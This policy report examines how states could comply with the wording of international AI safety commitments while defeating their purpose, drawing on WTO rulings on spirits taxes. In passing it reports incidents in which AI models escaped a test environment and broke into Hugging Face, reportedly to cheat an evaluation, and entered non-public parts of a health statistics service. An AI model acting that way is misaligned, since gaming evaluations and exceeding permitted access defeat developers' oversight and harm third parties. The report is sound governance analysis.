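# Detecting measures that keep the letter of international AI safety commitments and defeat their purpose

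## What have states promised on AI safety, and what is a facially neutral measure?

International AI safety commitments are promises governments make to one another about how they will develop, test and use advanced artificial intelligence. Each government carries out these promises through its own laws, definitions, exemptions and budgets, so it can follow the exact wording of what it signed and still pass laws that leave the promise with almost no effect. This report examines how an outsider could recognise such laws. Most of the tools come from trade tribunals, which have worked on a closely related problem since the 1950s.

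In a hypothetical case, two states agree that every AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations will undergo safety tests before release, and that they will send each other the results. The agreement leaves the definition of "release" to national law. A year later, one state passes a consumer protection act that defines releasing a product as selling it to the general public. The act covers household appliances as well as AI models and names no company. The country's laboratories now offer their newest models only to businesses, under contract, and forty thousand businesses sign up. Because these models have not legally been released, the agreement doesn't require tests, and the government sends its partner an accurate, on-time report that contains no test results.

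The text of the act is the same whether its drafters never thought about the agreement or thought about little else.

The act is a facially neutral measure, meaning a law, rule or government practice whose wording singles out no one and breaks no commitment, whatever its effect. Most such measures are harmless, since nearly all ordinary legislation fits the description. This one is a problem because it hollows out the agreement, meaning that it deprives the commitment of its intended effect while respecting its wording. Nobody can establish hollowing out by reading the text more closely, because it depends on what happens after the measure is adopted.

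Trade lawyers draw a related distinction between de jure discrimination, which is unequal treatment written into the text of a measure, and de facto discrimination, which is unequal treatment that a measure produces although its text is neutral. A tax of 20 percent on imported beer and 10 percent on domestic beer discriminates de jure. A tax of 20 percent on canned beer and 10 percent on bottled beer may well discriminate de facto if every domestic brewer uses bottles and every importer uses cans. Diebold (2010), in *Non-Discrimination and the Pillars of International Economic Law*, treats it as well established that trade rules prohibit both. An AI agreement could face both forms too. A rule that exempts state-owned laboratories from reporting would discriminate de jure. A rule that exempts laboratories with their own power stations could discriminate de facto if only state-owned laboratories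 have them.

### What governments had promised by December 2026

The widest set of promises dates from May 2024, when South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted a summit in Seoul. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to them. The governments promised less. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk, aiming to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. China attended but did not sign. Many of the companies did publish frameworks. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. It would be hard to call the lack of thresholds a breach, because the governments had promised only to work towards proposals,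 which a state could do by having its officials hold a few meetings.

The Council of Europe, a body of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and best known for its human rights court, has gone further in legal form by creating a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention deals more with human rights, democracy and the rule of law than with the dangers of the most capable models, and Article 3 limits its scope. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Research on systems not yet available for use is also mostly exempt. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures".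 These exceptions include much of what an AI safety agreement would be meant to cover.

The United States and China have held separate talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, written ahead of the latest round of talks, describes the Lima affirmation as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

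Contacts resumed at the Beijing summit of May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for Washington on the matter, announced a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in order "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a White House fact sheet, contains these terms, which Yonhap quotes in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

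The newest promise comes from a meeting of about an hour between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The unfinished business that the press has listed for that meeting concerns tariffs and includes a trade truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce expires on 10 January 2027.

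### How loose the wording is

The two governments use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House says that the leaders chose "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be only a matter of taste, since Trump's stated objection to "artificial" is that it makes intelligence sound fake. But a reader new to the phrase would take "super intelligence" to mean a small class of very capable systems, and a government that wanted to avoid disclosing an incident with an ordinary model could read it the same way.

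The incident channel has the same problem to a greater degree. In the American fact sheet, the channel is for "SI incidents". The Chinese version has a mechanism for AI-related incidents. The Associated Press described that version as a one-page statement with few details in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent spoke of alerts about serious incidents, a narrower category than either. Nobody has published a definition of any of the three. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes still found no public account of who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what should happen after an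 alert.

An episode disclosed by OpenAI illustrates the gap. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A government could choose whether to report this as a serious incident. If it preferred not to, it could cite the lack of evidence that patient records were reached, or the fact that the system belonged to a third country, and no published text would contradict it.

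Pre-release testing, the subject of the invented agreement above, is even further from being a promise. Bessent said in his November speech that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for evaluating advanced models before release, according to Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list the topic. Before the first round of talks, the consultant Paul Triolo guessed in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that negotiators would try to agree on basic definitions, such as what a frontier model is. Neither side has announced any agreed definitions.

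The Shenzhen understanding is the most striking case because Bessent, its main American spokesman, described its scope in several ways in one television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched" without human involvement.

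These are three different commitments. Taken literally, "any military decisions" includes a program that schedules truck repairs. "Major military actions" would exclude a strike on a single vehicle, or at least a defence ministry could say so. The version about launching an operation covers only its start, not the targets that software might pick on the third day. The first and third versions require only that humans be "involved", and an officer approving two hundred targets an hour would arguably satisfy that. Under the second, a ministry could cite the same officer as proof that the system was not "autonomous". The Lima affirmation of 2024 was stricter because it required control, and it applied that control to one identifiable decision.

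An interview is limited evidence, and the governments may hold fuller texts in private. But a state can hardly break a commitment worded this loosely, so it doesn't need an ingenious neutral law to escape it. Measures that keep the letter of a commitment and defeat its purpose become a real danger when promises get firmer, with numbers, deadlines and defined terms. That danger is best considered while those terms are still being drafted.

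### Binding force, verification and the two governments' views

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty among these promises. It requires five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council, and once in force it binds the states that have ratified it. The Seoul texts were voluntary, and the US-China understandings are political statements with no published legal instrument behind them.

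None of these commitments comes with verification in the arms control sense, in which one party to an agreement, or a body acting for all of them, finds out whether the others are keeping it. Usually, a state first declares, for example, how much enriched uranium it holds and where. The party or body doing the checking, called the verifier, then gathers independent evidence through inspectors, seals, cameras or satellites and compares it with the declaration. If the two disagree, someone has to judge whether the gap is an error or a violation, and the other parties decide what to do about it. Parties to the Council of Europe convention will report on themselves to a conference of their peers, which amounts to a declaration without independent evidence. For AI, researchers have proposed ways of supplying that evidence, many of them concerned with chips and data centres. But the state in the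 invented case would have passed even a perfect check of this kind, because its declaration was true. The verifier there needs to judge a law, and comparing declared facts with observed ones does not help with that.

The United States and China differ on who might build a verifier. Washington has been hostile to global institutions for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. A year later, at the summit that produced the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent has described keeping the lead over China as "of utmost importance" and believes that lead is why Beijing is willing to talk.

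Beijing speaks more warmly of common rules. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026) that Xi, speaking in Washington, called for keeping AI under human control and urged the two countries to pool their strengths "rather than guard against each other". China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In late 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China took Xi's mention of the plan as a sign of continued commitment, but added that its timeline, leadership and structure were unclear. A state gives up little by supporting an institution before anyone knows what it could require. One Chinese specialist, whose views AI Safety in China summarised, was blunter than the country's leaders, calling a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommending narrow exchanges on shared risks, including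 talks about terminology.

### The World Trade Organization and national treatment

For more than seventy years, states have used trade law to accuse one another of keeping the letter of a promise while violating its substance. The central text is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over when it began work in 1995. A WTO member that thinks another has broken the rules must first hold consultations. If those fail, it can ask for a panel, a first-instance tribunal, usually of three members, that examines both the facts and the law. The losing side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven, but that body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. A ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner,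 agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner may get permission to retaliate with trade measures of its own. The Appellate Body's reports are still the richest source on neutral-looking laws.

The most important rule here is national treatment, in Article III of the GATT. Once a foreign product has crossed the border, the importing state must treat it no less favourably than like domestic products. The rule exists because governments can easily use internal measures to defeat their tariff promises. A government that has agreed to cut its duty on foreign beer can still put that beer at a disadvantage through an internal tax or a labelling law. Article III therefore states that internal measures should not "afford protection to domestic production".

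Diebold breaks such rules into two comparisons. The first is whether the two things are alike enough for a difference in treatment to matter, and the second is whether one is treated worse than the other. Tribunals have disagreed about both. Diebold compared trade, investment and European Union law and found the standards so fragmented that states could not foresee what they were agreeing to. The most lenient standards catch only blatant discrimination, while the strictest start to interfere with governments that are pursuing honest domestic policies. Anyone who writes a test for AI agreements will also have to choose how strict to make it.

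Trade law is attractive because it offers decades of published, reasoned decisions on real statutes, argued by governments with strong incentives to expose the other side's motives and disguise their own. Using that record for AI is an extrapolation, since no trade tribunal has ruled on an AI safety commitment and no published verification scheme for AI appears to apply trade law's tests. The fit is also imperfect. A national treatment claim compares a foreign product with a domestic one, but the consumer protection act in the invented case treats every laboratory in the country alike, so a panel looking for discrimination between firms would find none. The verifier would have to compare something else, perhaps the number of models tested in the year before the act with the number tested in the year after.

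## How can a state defeat a commitment without breaking its wording?

The consumer protection act in the invented case defeats an agreement by defining one word. A government can get the same result in other ways, several of which don't need a law about AI. The table sorts them informally into six types, with an invented commitment for each. One measure can belong to two types.

| Type | Commitment | Measure | Effect | Innocent explanation |
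|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated threshold | Parties test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Parliament leaves the number alone for five years | Developers reach the same abilities with less computing, and the tests stop | Companies need stable rules |
| Narrow definition | Parties report serious AI incidents within three days | A statute defines an incident as an event that kills or injures someone | Break-ins and data thefts by AI models go unreported | Officials can't read thousands of trivial reports |
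| Exemption | Parties license the training of advanced models | The licensing act exempts research institutes | The leading laboratories register as research institutes | Universities can't afford licences |
| Secrecy law | Inspectors may read test records and interview staff | A data law requires a minister's approval before foreigners see company records | Approval takes a year | Every country protects trade secrets and personal data |
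| Starved regulator | Each party has an agency that reviews models before release | The budget freezes hiring across the whole government | The agency reviews a few models and waves the rest through | The deficit is too high |
| Relocation | Parties limit large training runs on their territory | A tax credit rewards companies that build data centres abroad | Laboratories train the same models in a third country | Electricity is cheaper there |

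An honest government might give any of the explanations in the last column, and most of the time they would be true.

### Thresholds that technology overtakes

A compute threshold imposes duties on AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. Legislators like such thresholds because a laboratory can work out before a training run whether it will exceed the limit, and an outsider can make a rough estimate from the number of chips and the length of the run. But legislators are worried about a model's ability, which the number of operations measures only indirectly. The measure becomes less reliable as developers learn to train more efficiently, because they can reach the same ability with fewer operations.

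Suppose that each year developers need only a third of the computing they needed the year before to reach the same ability. An ability that took C operations at the start then takes C/3^t after t years. If C was 10^26, it takes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, and a rule that begins at 10^26 no longer covers models with the ability it was written for. With a sixfold improvement each year, it takes about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

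Some evidence of how far this has gone came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the American company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that much recent progress came from better algorithms, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

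California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, uses that number as its threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The Claude models still fall below the threshold, because Anthropic's figure already includes those later stages. California requires no transparency report for a model below the threshold, and only encourages its developer to report a critical safety incident.

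New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on the larger model's outputs, in an attempt to catch abilities that a developer acquires cheaply.

The European Union set its threshold at a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. The European Commission can change the number without new legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including reach, which the act presumes once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A laboratory with forty thousand business customers, like those in the invented case, would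 have trouble avoiding designation on that ground.

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators warned that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature does not have to act on its recommendations.

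The consequences could be larger for international agreements, since many proposals rely on monitoring the big data centres where dangerous training would have to happen. The day after Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, suggested in *backslashN's Shortform* that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough for such training, or might already be. That probably goes too far, because a run of 10^25 operations still occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and another user pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26.

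Limits set in a different unit can also be evaded. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A state could therefore comply with a limit on pretraining loss while its laboratories put their effort into reinforcement learning.

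Companies can also design a product to fall below a threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule covered Nvidia's A100. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later offered the H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100. Exports of both were legal. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of its time, on about 2,000 H800s.

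In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about data exchange, and both chips fell under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In April 2025 the department required a licence for that chip too, and it began granting licences a few months later.

The rule here was unilateral and a company did the redesign, so no state was escaping its own promise. But the episode shows that a government can repair a threshold in a year if it wants the threshold to work. Amending an international agreement usually takes the consent of every party, so a state that gains from an obsolete threshold can keep it by withholding consent or by asking for more research first. That request would sound reasonable and might be justified. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early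 risk entrenching bad policy and governments that wait leave society exposed.

### Definitions and what falls outside them

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. The public learned of the incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it. SB 53 did not require it to, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

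State officials concluded that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason seems to be the law's four-part definition of a "critical safety incident". Two parts, stolen model weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term that covers only risks of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth, which comes closest to what happened, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

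McCandlish said instead that the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Both explanations could be right, since developers have to report only incidents that involve frontier models. But the two gaps need separate fixes, because lowering the threshold would not make a hack that injures nobody reportable, and broadening the definition of an incident would not cover a model trained with too few operations. A state that wanted to look cooperative could publicly close one gap and leave the other open.

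OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wants it to cover models that are still in training or evaluation. The company proposes that developers monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, which describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. The proposal would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research, so the law's definition would still be narrow.

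Nothing suggests that California's drafters meant to exclude such incidents. The law's narrow scope came out of an open political fight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill and then signed SB 53, and Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, says that choosing the narrower one was a mistake. The drafters also avoided the loophole in the invented case. Under SB 53 a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party for use, so a developer that sold only to businesses would still be deploying it.

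### Exemptions for security, research and public bodies

The Council of Europe's convention does not cover defence at all. A party may also leave out activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's own democratic institutions.

The drafters who excluded defence in 2024 were following an existing rule, since the Council's founding statute of 1949 already kept defence out of its work. The exclusion for national security is more worrying. "Related to" is a loose connection, "its" suggests that each state identifies its own interests, and the treaty has no procedure by which another party could test the claim. A government that placed its main AI laboratory under a national security programme could argue, with some justification, that the laboratory's work was now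 related to national security.

A state can more easily argue that a security exemption covers civilian models as those models enter security work. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed American security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If an intelligence service and a hospital use the same model, an exemption for activities related to security could cover most of the work done on that model before either received it.

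The EU AI Act is stricter on this point because Article 2 exempts AI systems only if they are used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system that also has civilian users is still covered. SB 53, a US state law, unsurprisingly leaves the lawful activity of the federal government out of its definition of catastrophic risk.

Research exemptions also need watching because the Hugging Face break-in happened at the research stage. These exemptions seem harmless to legislators, who picture a university department. The European convention's research exemption doesn't apply where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it is debatable whether a break-in at a software platform interferes with any of these.

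### Secrecy laws and inspectors

Domestic secrecy rules can defeat a commitment to admit inspectors, and the best real example comes from accounting. A 2002 American law made the auditors of every company listed in the United States subject to inspection by a public board, wherever the auditors worked. Chinese companies went on listing in New York, but Chinese rules on state secrets and archives stopped their auditors from handing over working papers without official approval. The board got full access only in 2022, two years after Congress passed a law under which the companies could be removed from American exchanges. China had no treaty obligation to admit the inspectors, but if it had, the same rules would have defeated that obligation, and China could have pointed out that it applied them to its own citizens too.

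SB 53 is a mild example. It lets developers redact their published safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it exempts incident reports from public records requests. But a developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

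Such redactions can remove important evidence. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Anthropic had let METR in under a private arrangement, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR had also negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. A treaty inspector without that right would have to submit a report that looked complete despite the redactions.

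Employment law can have the same effect. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after press reports. A state that enforced such contracts as written, as courts normally do, would still give inspectors the interviews it had promised, but the people interviewed would not talk.

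### Regulators without the means to regulate

Suppose that laboratories submit two models a month to a national agency, and that each review takes six examiners a month. With twelve examiners, the agency keeps up. The government then freezes all government hiring, AI companies offer the examiners three times their salary, and after two years only seven are left, enough to review one model each month. If the law treats a model as approved after thirty days, half of all new models now reach the market unexamined, even though the agency has missed no deadlines.

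In a similar case from trade law, the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body without breaking any rule, because WTO members appoint its judges by consensus and no member has to agree to a candidate. The United States said the judges had exceeded their mandate and ignored their deadlines, and some trade lawyers who deplored the blockade thought the complaint was partly fair.

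There is no proven case of a state defeating an AI commitment by underfunding it, but some questions about funding remain unanswered. The American executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI created several new tasks and relied on existing budgets to pay for them. One is a clearinghouse where the Treasury and other agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for 2027, and that it was unclear what resources agencies would have for developing tests of AI models. Haste is the most likely reason for these gaps, because the order gave the agencies thirty days to set up the clearinghouse.

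### Activity that moves elsewhere

Territory is a poor way to define obligations about AI, because people can use chips and models located in another country. In the first years of the American chip controls, a Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best chips but could lawfully rent time on them in a data centre in a third country, since the rules governed shipping and renting did not require shipping the chips to China. Similarly, American companies typically run their models on servers in the United States and sell access over the internet, so customers abroad can use a model that never leaves the country, as Tech Policy Press pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain*.

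The EU AI Act partly addresses this by covering any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. This rule doesn't cover a model that a company trains in Europe but offers only to customers elsewhere, or to nobody.

Work can also move between organisations. The heavier duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The statute counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a large laboratory can't escape these duties by splitting into smaller ones. But a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing stays under the limit however much it spends. The equivalent in an international agreement would be a state-funded institute with no revenue. The government that set it up could sincerely say that it wanted to help public science.

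### A voluntary framework that works like a licence

All of these measures leave a commitment with less effect than its wording suggests. A US order does the opposite. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), calls this a "voluntary framework", and section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", partly on the basis of a classified test of hacking ability.

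Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards. According to the national security law site Lawfare, Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because it could not tell in real time which users were foreign. An order that named foreigners therefore also cut off Americans, which is roughly the reverse of de facto discrimination. The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models within three weeks of the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

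*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, called the directive the preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. This is a fair description of the directive's effect but a less accurate reading of the order's text. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, so the disclaimer remained true when the department used its power over exports. It is doubtful that this power extends so far, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether giving someone access to a hosted model counts as an export at all.

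By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an article on a legal site, was describing the whole arrangement as licensing in practice. Participation is voluntary, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight has good reason to take part. The framework was still unpublished, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It could turn out weaker than its critics fear. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models narrowly.

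Suppose the United States had promised China to review advanced models before release. A Chinese lawyer who read only the June order would conclude that the United States had left the matter to the companies and was defeating the purpose of its promise. That conclusion could be badly wrong, and the lawyer could correct it only by looking at what companies did before each release.

### Hollowing out, drift and disagreement

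An outdated threshold looks the same whatever officials' reasons for keeping it. They may have kept it because it no longer worked, which is deliberate hollowing out. They may not have noticed that it was outdated, or not have got round to changing it, which is drift. Or they may believe the number is still right.

The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 looks like drift. President Biden had used the same number in an executive order in October 2023, when no publicly known model had crossed it, and California's legislators borrowed a figure people already knew. Anthropic supported SB 53 and called the number a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

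The reaction to that proposal is an example of honest disagreement. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected that the lower threshold would burden small developers and help rich laboratories. He estimated that leading models used roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Anthropic published its much lower figures. Sacks may still be right about other laboratories, which usually keep such numbers secret. Two governments could have the same argument for years in good faith, just as Washington and Beijing can sincerely use different names for the subject of their talks.

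Failure to update a threshold may be innocent at first, but it doesn't remain so indefinitely. If California's Department of Technology recommends a lower threshold, legislators who reject it with reasons are simply disagreeing. But when they leave the recommendation unanswered for years while more and more capable models fall below the old threshold, it becomes harder to believe that they haven't noticed. An agreement between states could create the same kind of record by requiring a yearly review of its thresholds, with a written answer from each party.

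Even then, motives will often be mixed. One executive told Fortune that OpenAI's request for stricter rules might also hinder its competitors, who are less able to absorb the cost (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). McCandlish expects a line at 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. A legislator cannot judge from either company's motive whether 10^25 is the right number.

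## How did trade panels find discrimination in laws that never mention origin?

Few governments say in a law that they want to protect their own distillers, and the officials who draft the law usually have several aims. Trade panels therefore look for discrimination in the market and in the law's structure. They developed much of their method in disputes over spirits, because many countries tax a local drink more lightly than imported whisky.

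In 1996 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on Japan's liquor tax, which favoured shochu, a spirit distilled almost exclusively in Japan. Under its report, *Japan* (1996), a state challenging an internal tax must normally show that the imported and domestic products compete directly, that the imports bear a heavier tax by more than a trivial amount, and that the tax applies "so as to afford protection to domestic production". Panels also check whether the heavier tax falls mainly on imports, because a tax that burdens imported and domestic products equally does not protect domestic producers.

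The panel that first heard the Japanese case had treated any more than trivial tax difference as proof of protection. The Appellate Body corrected this, ruling that a very large difference may be enough by itself but that otherwise a panel has to look further. The panel does not have to work out what the legislators wanted. The Appellate Body wrote that their aim may be hard to establish, but that the protective application of a measure can usually be discerned from its "design, the architecture, and the revealing structure". Panels have quoted those words ever since.

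### Which products compete

A tax on whisky can protect local producers only if they make something that competes with it, such as a local spirit. If they do, the tax may be keeping whisky out of the shops. A government defending its tax therefore often begins by arguing that the two drinks barely compete.

To decide whether two products are alike, panels compare their uses, physical properties and customs classifications, and consider local tastes and habits. They may also check whether buyers switch from one product to the other when prices change. There is no formula for combining these factors, and the Appellate Body acknowledged in the Japanese case that the decision takes discretionary judgement. It compared likeness to an accordion because the term is broader in some treaty provisions than in others.

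Panels read "like" most narrowly in the rule on taxing "like" products. Any extra tax on the import, however small, breaks Article III, and the complaining state need not separately prove that the tax protects domestic products. Vodka and shochu were alike in this strict sense. Whisky, brandy, rum and gin fell into the wider class of products that compete directly with shochu. A complaint about that class has to pass all three steps. Regulations other than taxes come under the general standard of national treatment.

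An AI agreement would need a similar decision about which models are comparable. The consumer protection act in the invented case works only if a model sold to businesses counts as different from one sold to the public. A trade panel would ask whether the two do the same work for the same kinds of user.

### Why panels look past sales figures

A complaining state does not have to show that it lost sales. In the Japanese case, the WTO judges held that Article III protects an equal competitive relationship, not a particular volume of trade, so a state cannot defend a tax by showing that it has had little or no effect on imports.

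One reason is that when a tax has protected local producers for decades, foreign brands may be rare and buyers may never have acquired a taste for them. Low imports would then seem to show that the tax hardly matters, even if the tax helped to cause them. The Appellate Body later refused to let a state defend itself by relying on a market that its own past protection had helped to shape. Sales also rise and fall with exchange rates, fashions and advertising, and a panel would have trouble separating these from the effect of a law.

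Panels still use numbers, but mainly to establish what share of domestic production and what share of imports fall into each of the law's categories, rather than to measure how many bottles the law kept out.

### Chile's tax on strong drink

Until late 1997 Chile taxed spirits by type. *Chile* (1999), the WTO panel report issued in June of that year, gives the old rates as 70 percent of the price for whisky, 25 percent for pisco, a grape spirit made in Chile, and 30 percent for all other spirits. Chile then passed a new law, partly to remove the kind of distinction that the WTO had condemned in Japan. From December 2000, after a transitional period, the tax would depend only on a drink's price and strength. Spirits of up to 35 degrees (35 percent alcohol) would pay 27 percent. The rate would rise by four percentage points for each further degree, reaching 47 percent for everything above 39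 degrees.

The European Communities complained anyway. Chile replied that it would tax a bottle at 40 degrees at 47 percent whether it came from Scotland or Chile, and that foreign distillers were free to make weaker drinks.

The Appellate Body rejected this in its December report, the WTO's *Chile* (1999). Chile wanted to compare only bottles within the same tax bracket, where the rates were naturally identical. But the panel had found that all these spirits competed with one another whatever their strength, and Chile had not appealed that finding. The right comparison was therefore across brackets, for example between an imported whisky at 40 degrees and a pisco at 35. This point would matter for any neutral measure, because a state that could confine the comparison to categories created by its own law could make almost any law look even-handed by choosing the right categories.

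Roughly 75 percent of domestic production would fall in the lowest bracket, taxed at 27 percent, while over 95 percent of imports would fall in the top bracket, taxed at 47 percent.

The Appellate Body then examined the scale. About half of all Chilean production had a strength of exactly 35 degrees, the last point before the tax began to climb, and the top rate started at the strength of most imports. Only about 5 percent of the spirits on the Chilean market had a strength between 35 and 39 degrees, where the tax rose with every degree. The graduated scale therefore worked in practice as two rates, 20 percentage points apart, with the higher rate 74 percent above the lower.

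The scale was also odd as a tax on alcohol. The rate was flat below 35 degrees and above 39, so a spirit of 50 degrees would be taxed at the same rate as one of 40. Chile said that the law had four aims: to maintain revenue, to remove the distinctions by type, to discourage drinking and to limit the burden of the reform on poorer people. It declined to explain how the scale served these aims and argued that they were irrelevant. The Appellate Body replied that an explanation might have helped, but that listing aims alone did not rebut the evidence. It added that a panel should ask how the visible features of a tax relate to its stated aims, not whether the tax is necessary to achieve them.

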